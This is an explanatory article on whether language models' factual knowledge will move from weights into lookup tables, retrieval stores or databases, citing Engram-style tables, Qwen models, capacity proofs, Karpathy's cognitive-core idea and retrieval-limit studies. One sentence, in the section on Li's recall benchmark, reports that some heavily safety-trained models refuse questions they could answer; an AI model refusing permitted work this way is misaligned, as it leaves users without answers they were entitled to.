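A language model normally runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, whose built-in memory is fast but scarce. A server can keep the table in its ordinary memory and send over the 16 rows while the GPU is still computing the first layer.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on an Nvidia H800 GPU by attaching a table of 100 billion parameters to models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model slowed from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second (1.9%), and the larger from 6,316 to 6,140 (2.8%). The test fetched every row from ordinary memory. A few common phrases account for most lookups, so a system that kept their rows on the GPU should slow down even less. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving the tables into pooled memory to reduce hardware costs further.

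Alibaba's Qwen team adopted the design in August 2026 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network and 51.2 billion in a table. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes the table as closely following Engram, with eight hash functions for pairs of tokens, eight for triples, and a separate gate for each of four streams. The table feeds into the network only once, at the second layer. Each row has 160 numbers, so 16 rows make a vector of 2,560. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, a copy of the model's documentation, lists 20 million entries, which matches the table's 51.2 billion parameters if each entry is a full set of 16 rows.

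At two bytes per number, the table takes up 95.4 GiB. LMSYS, whose developers maintain software for running language models, compared the model's speed with the table on the GPUs and in ordinary memory. With up to four requests at a time, the speeds differed by less than 0.1%. Moving the table to ordinary memory freed about 23 GiB on each of four GPUs, and the space for text the model was processing grew from 1.84 to 3.28 million tokens.

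Qwen4-Max came out in November with a lookup table that adds 328 billion parameters, according to Guyot (2026) in *Qwen4-Max*, an article for the French technology site Clubic. At two bytes each, those parameters would take up about 656 GB, more GPU memory than most single servers would have left after loading the rest of the model.

Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in early December, brought the design to home computers. The "35B" in its name leaves out the table. The model's page from Qwen gives a total of 57 billion parameters, and Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, breaks this down into 35 billion for the main network, 20.5 billion for the table and 2 billion for a module that drafts several tokens ahead. Each row has 128 numbers, so the amount the model reads per token is

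$$16 \text{ rows} \times 128 \text{ numbers} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} = 4 \text{ KiB}$$

The whole table takes up 20.5 billion × 2 bytes, or about 41 GB, so the model reads about one ten-millionth of it for each token. If the table were ten times larger, the model would still read 16 rows, or 4 KiB, per token.

This is why even a disk is fast enough. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026) reports about 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory, with a compressed 11.5 GB table stored in ordinary memory or on a solid-state drive. At that speed, the model would read about half a megabyte of full-precision rows per second. Forcing the table onto the GPU, where the rest of the model already occupied 22.3 GiB, made the model about 60 times slower. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* guide describes an 8-bit version that is a 62.3 GB download but needs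 only 40.5 GB of weights in memory.

Excluding the drafting module, the table makes up about 37% of this model, well above the 20 to 25% that worked best in DeepSeek's experiment. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek counted a parameter in the table as equal to a parameter in an expert, whereas someone running the model at home pays much less for disk space than for GPU memory. The cheaper the storage, the more sense it makes to have a table larger than the optimum on the U-shaped curve.

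### Other ways to choose a row

The smallest models in Google's Gemma 4 family use a simpler table, indexed by single tokens instead of phrases, with a separate set of rows for each layer. *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the dimensions for one of these models as 262,144 tokens by 256 numbers by 35 layers, or about 2.3 billion parameters. The table doesn't need hashing because the vocabulary is small enough for every token to have its own row. But within each layer, "Wales" has the same row in "Princess of Wales" as it does anywhere else, so the rest of the network has to distinguish the two uses.

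Memory layers, an older design, choose rows by meaning. The model turns its internal state into a query vector, compares it with learned vectors called keys, and returns a weighted mixture of the values stored with the best matches. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so one common version splits each key into two halves. With 1,000 options for each half, the model can search a million combinations in about 2,000 comparisons.

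Unlike Engram, a memory layer could therefore send "the Boardwalk" to different rows depending on whether the text was about music or the seaside, and two differently worded questions to the same row. Its disadvantage is that, as with experts, the computer cannot determine which rows it needs until the calculation reaches that layer, so it has much less time to fetch them from slower memory.

### External hardware, internal knowledge

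A learned lookup table contains parametric knowledge, even when it is stored on a disk. LMSYS describes the numbers in Qwen's table as fixed model weights, and training sets them in the same way as the model's other weights. The table can easily be mistaken for an external store because both can be very large and can be kept off the GPU.

Each time a phrase appears in training, the rows for that phrase change slightly. After thousands of appearances, the rows reflect a blend of all the texts that contained it, along with other phrases that share those rows. Training doesn't record which document caused which change. An engineer can log which row the model read when it wrote "Oasis", but can't trace that row back to an article about the band, so a table cannot provide the provenance needed for faithful citation. If a false claim was common in the training data, its influence is mixed in with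 everything else.

The table is also tied to the model it was trained with. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ and the layers after them were trained to use the table's particular values, so another model couldn't use the table without further training. A copy of Wikipedia, by contrast, works with any model that can read it. The table's contents also stay fixed after training unless someone changes the rows, which is possible but has side effects.

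In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) combine trained memories with a store that records its sources. They leave the weights of an ordinary language model unchanged and add a small network trained to imitate the predictions of a nearest-neighbour search over Wikipedia, like the one in kNN-LM. This network gives similar corrections without any search, which saves time, but nobody can see which stored passages a correction came from. A second trained memory works directly on the tokens, and a router sets how much weight each memory and the original model get at each token.

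New facts go into a separate store, where each entry contains a question, its answer and a record of the source. The system finds the best entry once per question, and a gate estimates whether its answer is correct. The final prediction is

$$p(y) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{core}}(y) + \alpha\,p_{\text{store}}(y)$$

where $p_{\text{core}}$ comes from the model and its trained memories. If the gate accepts the entry, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{store}}$ gives all its probability to the next token of the stored answer, so the system copies that answer exactly. If the gate rejects it, $\alpha$ is 0. Lu and colleagues kept the store out of the router's control because the store may be empty while the router is learning, and the router would learn to ignore it.

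The combined system raised average scores on factual questions by 15.6% for Mistral-7B and 10.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also began answering about three times as quickly as systems that retrieve text. However, the store used in these tests contained questions and answers from the training portions of the same question sets, which probably made it more useful than it would be on unfamiliar questions. An organisation would have to turn its own documents into questions and answers before loading them.

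## The case that knowledge will move out of the weights

The case starts from the complaint that training is a poor way to record particular facts, which is why Asai and colleagues proposed replacing purely parametric models with retrieval-based ones. Besides errors, size, and the difficulty of checking and updating parametric models, they pointed out that people have no easy way to get their data removed from a trained model, whereas an operator can delete a document from an external store. They doubted that scaling alone would fix these problems, because many of them come from trying to keep everything in the parameters.

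One example compares the two designs on the question of which five US states have the highest economic output per person. The parametric model's list includes Connecticut and omits Washington. With the 2022 figures in its input, the model correctly includes Washington. But both lists begin with the District of Columbia, which isn't a state, so retrieval corrected the data but not the model's reading of the question.

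Asai and colleagues also explained why such models were not yet widely used. Retrievers look for text that resembles the question, which works well when the answer is a sentence in Wikipedia. But the most useful text for a reasoning problem may look quite different from the problem, and retrieval had brought only marginal gains on reasoning tasks. Models could also overlook much of a long input, and searching billions of embeddings could require hundreds of GPUs. Asai and colleagues accepted that retrieval might not eliminate hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact.

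Their solution was to design the retriever and the model together and train them jointly at large scale. Developers have mostly added search to existing parametric models instead, so retrieval has spread as a supplement rather than a replacement.

### Facts that few documents mention

The argument about factual errors is strongest for obscure facts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, the questions about obscure subjects that the KARLA team later used. On its 14,000 questions, larger models did better on popular subjects but hardly any better on obscure ones, where retrieval helped a lot. Mallen and colleagues then built a system that retrieved only when necessary, which improved its answers and reduced its running costs.

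Those models are several generations old, and newer evidence suggests that size does help with rare facts, though slowly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested how many the models could answer from their weights. Some of the harder questions ask when a little-known institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of supporting evidence, such as a paper or a co-author.

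Li compared 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and Li's figures imply a gain of about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer questions about researchers with only 10 to 50 citations.

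Newer models did no better at factual recall than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On general tests of ability, the model size needed for a given score has been halving about every 3.5 months. If factual recall had followed the same trend, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month.

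This is the best evidence for moving facts out of the weights. If developers can keep shrinking the part of a model that reasons but not the part that stores facts, facts will take up a growing share of the parameters, and developers will save more by storing them elsewhere.

Recall probably tracks model size somewhat less closely than Li's data suggest, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. Some heavily safety-trained models also refuse questions they could have answered, which can lower their scores by tens of percentage points.

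Newer models also know facts that were too obscure for older ones. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, but it made up the names of the challenges. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 could all list real challenges from several years. A model with a search tool could have found the challenges as soon as the organisers put them online.

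### How many facts fit in the weights

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on controlled sets of simple facts, such as the capital of the USA, and found that the models stored at most about two bits per parameter. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. The estimate held even when they compressed each parameter to eight bits. Bojie Li cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

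Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that there must be a limit of this kind. If a model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each, its weights can take at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. Now suppose the model has to learn facts about $n$ people, with one value for each attribute $a$ (birthplace, occupation and so on), and that attribute $a$ has $V_a$ possible values. The number of possible sets of facts is the product of all the $V_a$, raised to the power $n$. Each set needs its own setting of the weights, since otherwise the model would give the same answers for two sets that differ. There must therefore be at least as many settings as sets of facts, and taking logarithms gives

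$$P \geq \frac{n}{b} \sum_a \log_2 V_a$$

In the experiments, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. The base-2 logarithms of these counts add up to about 31 bits of information per person. If a parameter holds two bits in practice, a model needs about 16 parameters per person, or about 125 billion for eight billion people.

A model that can query a database does not have this limit. Houliston and colleagues described a network of at most eight layers that could make such queries. The network identifies which attribute the question is about, writes the start of the matching query and copies in the person's name. When the database returns a value, the network copies it into its answer. The number of parameters the network needs grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on how many people are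 in the database.

They also trained very small models, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, to see whether this happened in practice. Models without a database needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed levelled off at around 1,000 facts. Below that number, the models memorised the answers even though they could have looked them up, and they failed when given a new database. Above it, they learned to write queries that worked on any database of the same kind.

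The proof assumes a perfect database and questions in a fixed format, which rules out most of the ways retrieval fails. In practice, a user may misspell a name, two people may have the same name, or the answer may be in a paragraph the retriever doesn't find. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

The limit on memorisation is looser for real facts than for random ones, because real facts follow patterns. When Houliston and colleagues made relatives more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, the models needed fewer parameters to learn the same number of facts. They add that the line between facts and rules is often unclear, since a model could either memorise a theorem or derive it from axioms.

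Two bits per parameter is also plenty for common knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that the strongest models had more trouble recalling such facts than storing them. The limit matters more for the much larger body of facts that few people ask about. Bojie Li cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Extra capacity doesn't help with private records or facts that changed after training.

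The limit applies to a model's total parameters, but some parameters take much less compute to use than others. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can store the facts about a person in that person's embedding, with a separate block of numbers for each attribute. A small network picks out the block for the attribute in question, and its width only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of people. The total number of parameters is about the same as in earlier designs, because each person still has an embedding, but the model looks up only the embeddings for its input.

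Learned lookup tables save resources in the same way. The capacity argument is therefore a good reason to move facts out of the main network, but a weaker reason to move them out of trained parameters altogether, since a developer could build a bigger table instead.

Houliston and colleagues give another reason to prefer a database, this time for models that are already trained. They trained Llama and SmolLM models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters to memorise between 500 and 50,000 invented facts. This made the models worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The smaller models lost the most, but even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Training the same models to query a database left their scores almost unchanged, and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts to make lookup worthwhile. The comparison may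 exaggerate the harm from memorising facts in general, since pretraining mixes facts with much other text that helps the model keep its other abilities.

### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks that memorised knowledge also holds back a model's reasoning. He explained why in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. According to Karpathy, pretraining does two unrelated things: it fills a model with knowledge, and it develops the procedures the model uses to solve problems. He thinks models rely too heavily on the knowledge, so agents struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet. People are bad at memorising, and he considers this an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. He would like to remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep the problem-solving procedures,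 which he calls the "cognitive core".

Karpathy describes what a model remembers from training as a "hazy recollection", whereas text in the context window is directly accessible. A model's answer to a question about a book is often roughly right, but it is much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window.

Patel compared how much a model can store per token in its weights and in its context window. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model processes a token in its context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data, roughly 35 million times as much. This ratio overstates the difference in useful information, because a token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 can carry at most 17 bits. But 0.07 bits is still far too little to preserve most of the training text.

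Karpathy predicted that in 20 years a core with a billion parameters might hold a productive conversation, recognise when it didn't know a fact and look it up. He thinks current models are so large mainly because most web text is junk and they use most of their parameters to memorise it. Better models could pick out cleaner training data, and developers could then train a much smaller model to imitate a larger one. Patel suggested that the core might be smaller still, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was already far better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion parameters. Karpathy replied that a model needs some basic knowledge because it can't think effectively if it has to look everything up.

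Karpathy's billion-parameter figure is an intuition, and he offered no experiment to support it. Bojie Li's results fit the idea that reasoning can be compressed more than facts, but they don't show that removing facts would improve reasoning. Karpathy's suggestion that the largest models have been shrinking is also uncertain. Li estimated in April 2026 that several closed models were larger than the largest open-weight one, though each estimate could be off by a factor of three.

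A core like this would also need to recognise the gaps in its knowledge, which is hard. In its answer about Hackergame, GPT-4o knew enough about the contest to produce plausible names for the challenges, and a model that can produce a plausible answer may never start a search.

### Stores written for machines

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, predicted a division similar to Karpathy's in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022). Language models had by then memorised the first 824 digits of pi. Drexler found it implausible that training a trillion-parameter model was the best way to store the 824th digit accurately and efficiently. He expected large bodies of detailed knowledge to go into external stores, while common sense and frequently used skills stayed in the network. He was more interested than Karpathy in what the store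 should look like.

Drexler proposes that the stores hold embeddings instead of ordinary text, with links connecting them much as grammar connects the words of a sentence. He calls these quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. His longer report *QNRs* (2021) argues that they would be more expressive than natural language and easier to compute with.

In *Large Knowledge Models* (2025), Drexler describes how AI systems could build such stores from all publicly available information. The systems would convert text into embeddings, compare what different sources claim, draw further conclusions and record the sources behind each one. The stores would keep the results of this work, whereas an ordinary RAG system has to interpret its documents again for every question. People could add or remove entries without retraining a model, which Drexler thinks would help with both safety and accuracy.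 He expects many competing stores, some of them private, and estimates that converting the text would cost about as much as training a large model.

Drexler's stores would combine features of the learned lookup table and the document collection. Their entries would be vectors, as in the table, but each would be a separate item with its sources attached. The article proposes this design but doesn't report a working system or any tests.

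One reader of the 2022 post doubted that designers could control where knowledge ends up. The reader argued that if designers restrict one part of a system to tidy, understandable entries, training will put other useful knowledge into the unrestricted parts. Drexler answered that the design influences where knowledge goes, since designers can give each agent enough capacity for its own tasks and not much more. This would limit how much an agent could memorise, but a small network could still memorise some facts that its designers wanted in the store.

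Sharing a store of embeddings between different models would raise the same problem as sharing a lookup table, unless developers trained the models to use a common format or built a translator between them. Drexler is probably right that text loses some of the detail a model could express in vectors, but every language model can already read text, so developers would have no reason to adopt a new format unless it were much better.

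## The case that knowledge will stay in the weights

People who expect knowledge to stay in the weights mostly think that facts and reasoning develop together, so a model with fewer facts would be worse at thinking, searching and using what it found. Karpathy, by contrast, regards memorised facts as a burden on a model's reasoning.

### Facts as material for thought

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) predicts that the idea of a cognitive core will turn out to be wrong. He imagines a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge, and thinks this person would in practice be "kind of dumb", as young people often are. He accepts that carrying extra knowledge takes computing power and that small models are the best practical choice for now. But he doesn't believe that knowledge hinders a model, and he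 doubts that a billion-parameter model could hold every kind of conversation a person might want.

In his interview, Karpathy describes a case where knowledge did seem to get in the way. He had written his own version of a standard component for training on several GPUs, and the coding models he tried kept going back to the standard one. Mowshowitz has noticed the same habit but blames the models' inability to take in a correction. Either weaker memories or better instruction-following could have prevented the mistake, so the example doesn't settle whether knowledge was the problem.

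The comparison with young people is also weak evidence, because people who know less have usually had less practice at thinking too. Mowshowitz also lists "access to diverse context" among the things that thinking requires, and an external store could supply some of that.

Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin have founded a company, Engram, on a similar view. (It is different from DeepSeek's lookup table of the same name.) In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe training a separate model for each team of workers, to give it the knowledge of the organisation that an employee has after several years. They mostly train adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model, on the team's documents and conversations with AI agents.

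They give several reasons for putting this knowledge in the weights:

- Lin argues that a model has to recall basic facts to take the next step in its thinking. If it had to look up each one, it wouldn't get far.
- An employee may notice that a colleague's project resembles an older one that nobody has asked about. Lin thinks such associations can form only in weights, because a retriever looks for what someone asked it to find.
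- Much of what an employee knows about people and priorities isn't written in any single document.
- Agents read the same files over and over. Biderman says that training can reduce the number of tokens a model processes a hundredfold.

Biderman also argues that if OpenAI had to win a mathematics olympiad in a week, it would turn textbooks into training data and train its model on them, rather than build a catalogue for the model to consult. This is persuasive for skills such as methods of proof, which don't go out of date. But a company's staff and plans change constantly, and Biderman concedes that facts like these are hard to keep current in weights. The hundredfold saving is a company's claim about its own product, and it leaves out the computing needed for training.

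People who favour external memory can accept much of this. Karpathy agrees that a core needs some basic knowledge, and Biderman and Lin expect their models to keep using search tools. Biderman says that what to internalise is an unsolved problem. He gives the examples of a hotel room number from a year ago, which belongs in a notebook, and the password to one's home, which is worth memorising.

Oriol Vinyals, who helped create RETRO and now co-leads Google's Gemini project, takes the opposite view in the podcast episode *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. He argues that memory kept outside the weights, in something like a file system, is more practical for a service with many users. If the memory were in the weights, a company with millions of customers would have to train, store and load separate weights for each of them.

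### Knowing what to search for

A model that relies on search still needs knowledge to search well. It has to detect when it lacks information, write a query for it and judge whether the results are useful. Biderman thinks that the main problem with retrieval is deciding what to look for, and that this depends on an intuition that training can put in the weights.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how much search agents depend on what they already know, mainly using BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them in at least one of four attempts. The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries took that information from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. The share rose above 60% in the later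 rounds of a search.

The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer and left the search tool running. Six models averaged 26.1% accuracy without search and 6.2% with search over the remaining documents. They conclude that agents guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. The result also shows that the agents judged evidence poorly, because they gave up correct answers when the remaining documents, some chosen to mislead, didn't support them. When the right evidence was available and agents retrieved it, they used it less than a third of the time.

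This is good evidence that today's agents search with the help of their parametric knowledge, but weaker evidence that they need a lot of it. Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4% on BrowseComp, while MiniMax scored 44.5%. With tools, DeepSeek scored 69.8% and MiniMax 73.0%, which narrowed the gap from about 24 points to about 3.

The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model answered fewer than 2% of these from its weights. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets. This result supports keeping knowledge in the weights, because agents search much less well when they can't guess the answer in advance, but it also supports retrieval, because models can't answer questions about new facts without searching.

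Some researchers think the remedy is better training in search. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) tries to teach small models to be effective search agents, and *AdaSearch* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to balance a model's own knowledge against searching. It may also matter which knowledge a model keeps. To find out who first played at the Boardwalk club, an agent needs to know that clubs host bands and that music histories record first concerts, but it needs no knowledge of the Boardwalk itself.

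### What retrievers miss

Even a well-phrased query fails if the retriever can't return the right documents. Most retrievers represent each document with a single embedding, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that this limits which combinations of documents a query can return.

A small invented example shows why. Four people, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, have six hobbies, and a different pair shares each one. Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers, so that each person is a point on a circle, and the retriever returns the two people closest to the query. If the points are in the order Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, a query can return any two neighbours, such as Ana and Ben or Dev and Ana. But no query can return Ana and Cara, because Ben or Dev will always be closer than one of them. No query can return Ben and Dev, for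 the same reason. Moving the points only changes which two pairs fail. With a third number in each embedding, all six pairs become possible.

The general result covers $n$ documents and every possible set of $k$ of them. Weller and colleagues require each relevant document to score higher than each irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$. The number of dimensions $d$ must then satisfy

$$d \geq \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

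where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents. Each set needs its own query vector, and the vectors for two different sets must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Only a limited number of vectors can be that far apart in $d$ dimensions.

If $\gamma$ is 0.1, which is roughly typical, the embeddings for a store of a million documents need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair and at least 3,296 to return every possible set of a thousand. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, but users will never ask for most of the possible sets.

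Weller and colleagues therefore built LIMIT, a test with very simple questions. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people and their tastes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into their first 100 results. In a version with only 46 descriptions, no embedding model got all the correct ones into its first 20 results.

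The theorem can't explain these failures, because the team also showed that 12 dimensions are enough for the small version if a computer adjusts the vectors directly. Later work suggests that the problem is training. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions the best possible embeddings need grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds that on realistic tests, retrievers also fall well short of what their document embeddings allow. It also proves that learning to embed the queries can be very hard even when good embeddings exist.

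Other kinds of retriever do better on LIMIT. Keyword search came close to a perfect score, though its score fell by about 89% when the researchers replaced words in the small version with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it read the 46 descriptions directly. Reading every document this way would be too slow for a large store, but it works for checking a shortlist. Retrievers that keep several vectors per document also scored much higher than those that keep one. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) describes tasks where single vectors would have to be exponentially large but several vectors of manageable size are enough.

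Retrievers also have more ordinary gaps. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular people and things, but that simple tests can predict which ones, so an engineer could deal with them in advance.

These results are a strong argument against relying on one embedding search. They are a weaker argument against external memory in general, since a search agent can combine several methods and KARLA's database lookups use no embeddings. Weights have a similar problem, as Calderon and colleagues found that the best models often couldn't recall facts they had stored.

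### Reaching facts the weights already hold

Better training can partly fix that recall problem. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which are trained to work through a question before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models recalled facts better, by up to 13 percentage points on PopQA and up to 24 on a test of medical codes.

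When asked what code 57.95 means in a standard list of medical procedures, an ordinary model immediately guesses a description and gets it wrong. A reasoning model recalls the code's chapter, then the group of codes around it, and reaches the correct answer, the replacement of a urinary catheter. Zhang and colleagues told ordinary models to work through the list in this way, and this closed most of the gap with reasoning models, so the facts must already have been in the ordinary models' weights. For DeepSeek's models, the gap fell from 23.7 points to 7.5.

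Released models differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used reinforcement learning to train it on questions about obscure facts that it couldn't answer. They then tested it on different facts that were common in large bodies of text but that it had also failed to recall. Accuracy on these rose from 0 to 10.1%, while ordinary training on the same questions and answers raised it to only 0.96%. Most of the gain came from having the model make fresh attempts throughout training and learn from the ones that succeeded.

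This supports Calderon and colleagues' view that recall is worth improving. It also strengthens the argument about use, since the skill of working towards a half-remembered fact probably also helps in choosing a search query. But the trained model still failed on about 90% of the test facts, and reinforcement learning can't recover a fact that was never stored in the weights. The best PopQA score in the study was 70%, from the reasoning version of Kimi K2.5. Even the smallest KARLA model scored higher with its database, although the two teams ran the test differently.

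### Turning documents into parameters

A developer can also retrieve text once and then train its contents into parameters. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of this kind. Its definition covers parameters that a separate process produces and that stay distinct from the main model when it runs. This includes adapters and DeepSeek's lookup tables but excludes ordinary fine-tuning, which blends new knowledge into the existing weights.

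The simplest version gives every document its own adapter, as *RoDeL* (2026) explains. Each adapted weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ holds what the model learned from the document. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. The model has to process text in the window every time, whereas most of the computation for an adapter happens once, when the developer makes it.

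ResMem, which Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, introduced, trains one memory on the whole of English Wikipedia. The researchers give a language model a piece of text along with related passages and record its predictions for each next token. They then run the same model without the passages and train a memory of 1.54 billion parameters to make up the difference. The model itself doesn't change. When it answers a question, the system computes

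$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, s$$

where $z_{\text{base}}$ contains the model's scores for every possible next token, $s$ contains the memory's corrections and $\gamma$ sets their strength. An earlier method, MLP Memory, trains its memory to imitate a nearest-neighbour search, without reference to what the main model would have predicted. It is therefore more likely to overrule a correct answer.

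On 38,627 questions, ResMem corrected 704 of the base model's wrong answers and made 381 of its right answers wrong. MLP Memory corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. The average F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, rose from 32.83% for the base model to 34.48% with ResMem. Preparing the training material for about a sixty-fourth of Wikipedia took 32 GiB of storage, compared with 602 GiB for the nearest-neighbour method.

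The improvement is small for a memory more than a fifth the size of the 7-billion-parameter model it supports. ResMem also beat retrieval, but only a weak keyword search that lowered the model's average F1 to about 29.5%. In the KARLA paper, putting the right facts in the prompt more than doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's PopQA score.

*MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more impressive results. The method turns a collection of documents into questions and answers, including some that connect several documents, and trains a 14-billion-parameter memory model on them. A second model, which stays unchanged, breaks the user's question into simpler ones, sends these to the memory model in plain English and works out an answer from the replies. The table shows accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash as the second model.

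| Test | Best retrieval system (%) | MeMo (%) | Given exactly the right documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 66.3 | 66.7 | 88.3 |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 26.6 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several articles) | 57.0 | 60.2 | 73.0 |

MeMo did best on long stories, where an answer may depend on events scattered through a book and no single passage contains it. It was also less affected by irrelevant material. Adding as many irrelevant documents as useful ones lowered the best retrieval system's score by 5 to 6 points (with a smaller second model), while MeMo's score fell by less than 2 points on one test and not at all on the other.

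The last column supports the case for retrieval. On all three tests, reading the right documents still worked better than asking a model trained on them, so a better retriever could overtake MeMo. MeMo is also harder to update than an ordinary store, where someone can just add the new files. For NarrativeQA, the team trained on about 1.3 million questions and answers drawn from only ten documents. Training two memories on half the material each and merging them took a third less computing, but accuracy with Gemini fell from 53.6% to 34.5%.

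Huang, Xie and colleagues accept that text is the better choice when people need exact quotations or sources, or need to delete particular items or revise the contents. *Route to Remember* (2026) found two more weaknesses in its own parametric memory. The memory handled recent material well but lost facts as they aged, and it couldn't detect when a fact had never been recorded. The proposed solution is to let the weights answer first and then check the answer against a text store. This would keep much of the speed of parametric memory but would still require a text store.

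### Why retrieval stayed out of pretraining

In 2021, RETRO, which built retrieval into the network's layers, seemed to offer a cheaper way to build a strong model. In slides for a conference talk, Borgeaud and colleagues explained that making a model larger improves both its memory of the training data and its ability to generalise, and that they wanted to add memory separately. Developers nevertheless kept adding search to finished models.

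Some of the reasons are documented, such as the small gains on reasoning and how much computing large stores required. Biderman also recalls that earlier attempts to pretrain models to search for facts instead of internalising them were hard to scale, while the whole field knew how to keep improving the standard recipe. The remark is brief, and Biderman's company depends on training knowledge into weights, but what it describes fits the other evidence.

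The rest is conjecture. Making a model larger improved both its generalisation and its memory, whereas RETRO mainly improved memory, so a developer with more money had good reason to spend it on a larger model. Placing retrieved text in the prompt was also much simpler than using RETRO, and it let developers change the search system without retraining anything. Longer context windows then made this method more useful. Some of the benefit of pretraining with retrieval may also remain when the model no longer has a store. Han, He and colleagues cite InstructRetro, a later model pretrained with retrieval, as one of several projects that carried the benefits over to models that answer without retrieval.

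Alibaba adopted DeepSeek's design for a learned lookup table in the same year that DeepSeek described it. Like RETRO, the table adds memory with little extra computation, but it needs no document store or search during training, and the developer can train it along with the rest of the network. If developers choose designs for this kind of convenience, they will probably keep putting general knowledge into parameters and use external stores mainly for facts that are private, recent or too obscure to be worth the space.

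## Can factual knowledge be separated from reasoning?

Karpathy's cognitive core would work only if a model could lose most of its facts and still reason well, and Mowshowitz expects that it couldn't. To test this directly, researchers could remove facts from a model and check that it can no longer answer questions from memory. They would then check whether it can use the missing facts when given them as text, and whether it can still solve problems that need few facts, such as logic puzzles. If the model gets worse only at answering from memory, the facts were separable from the reasoning.

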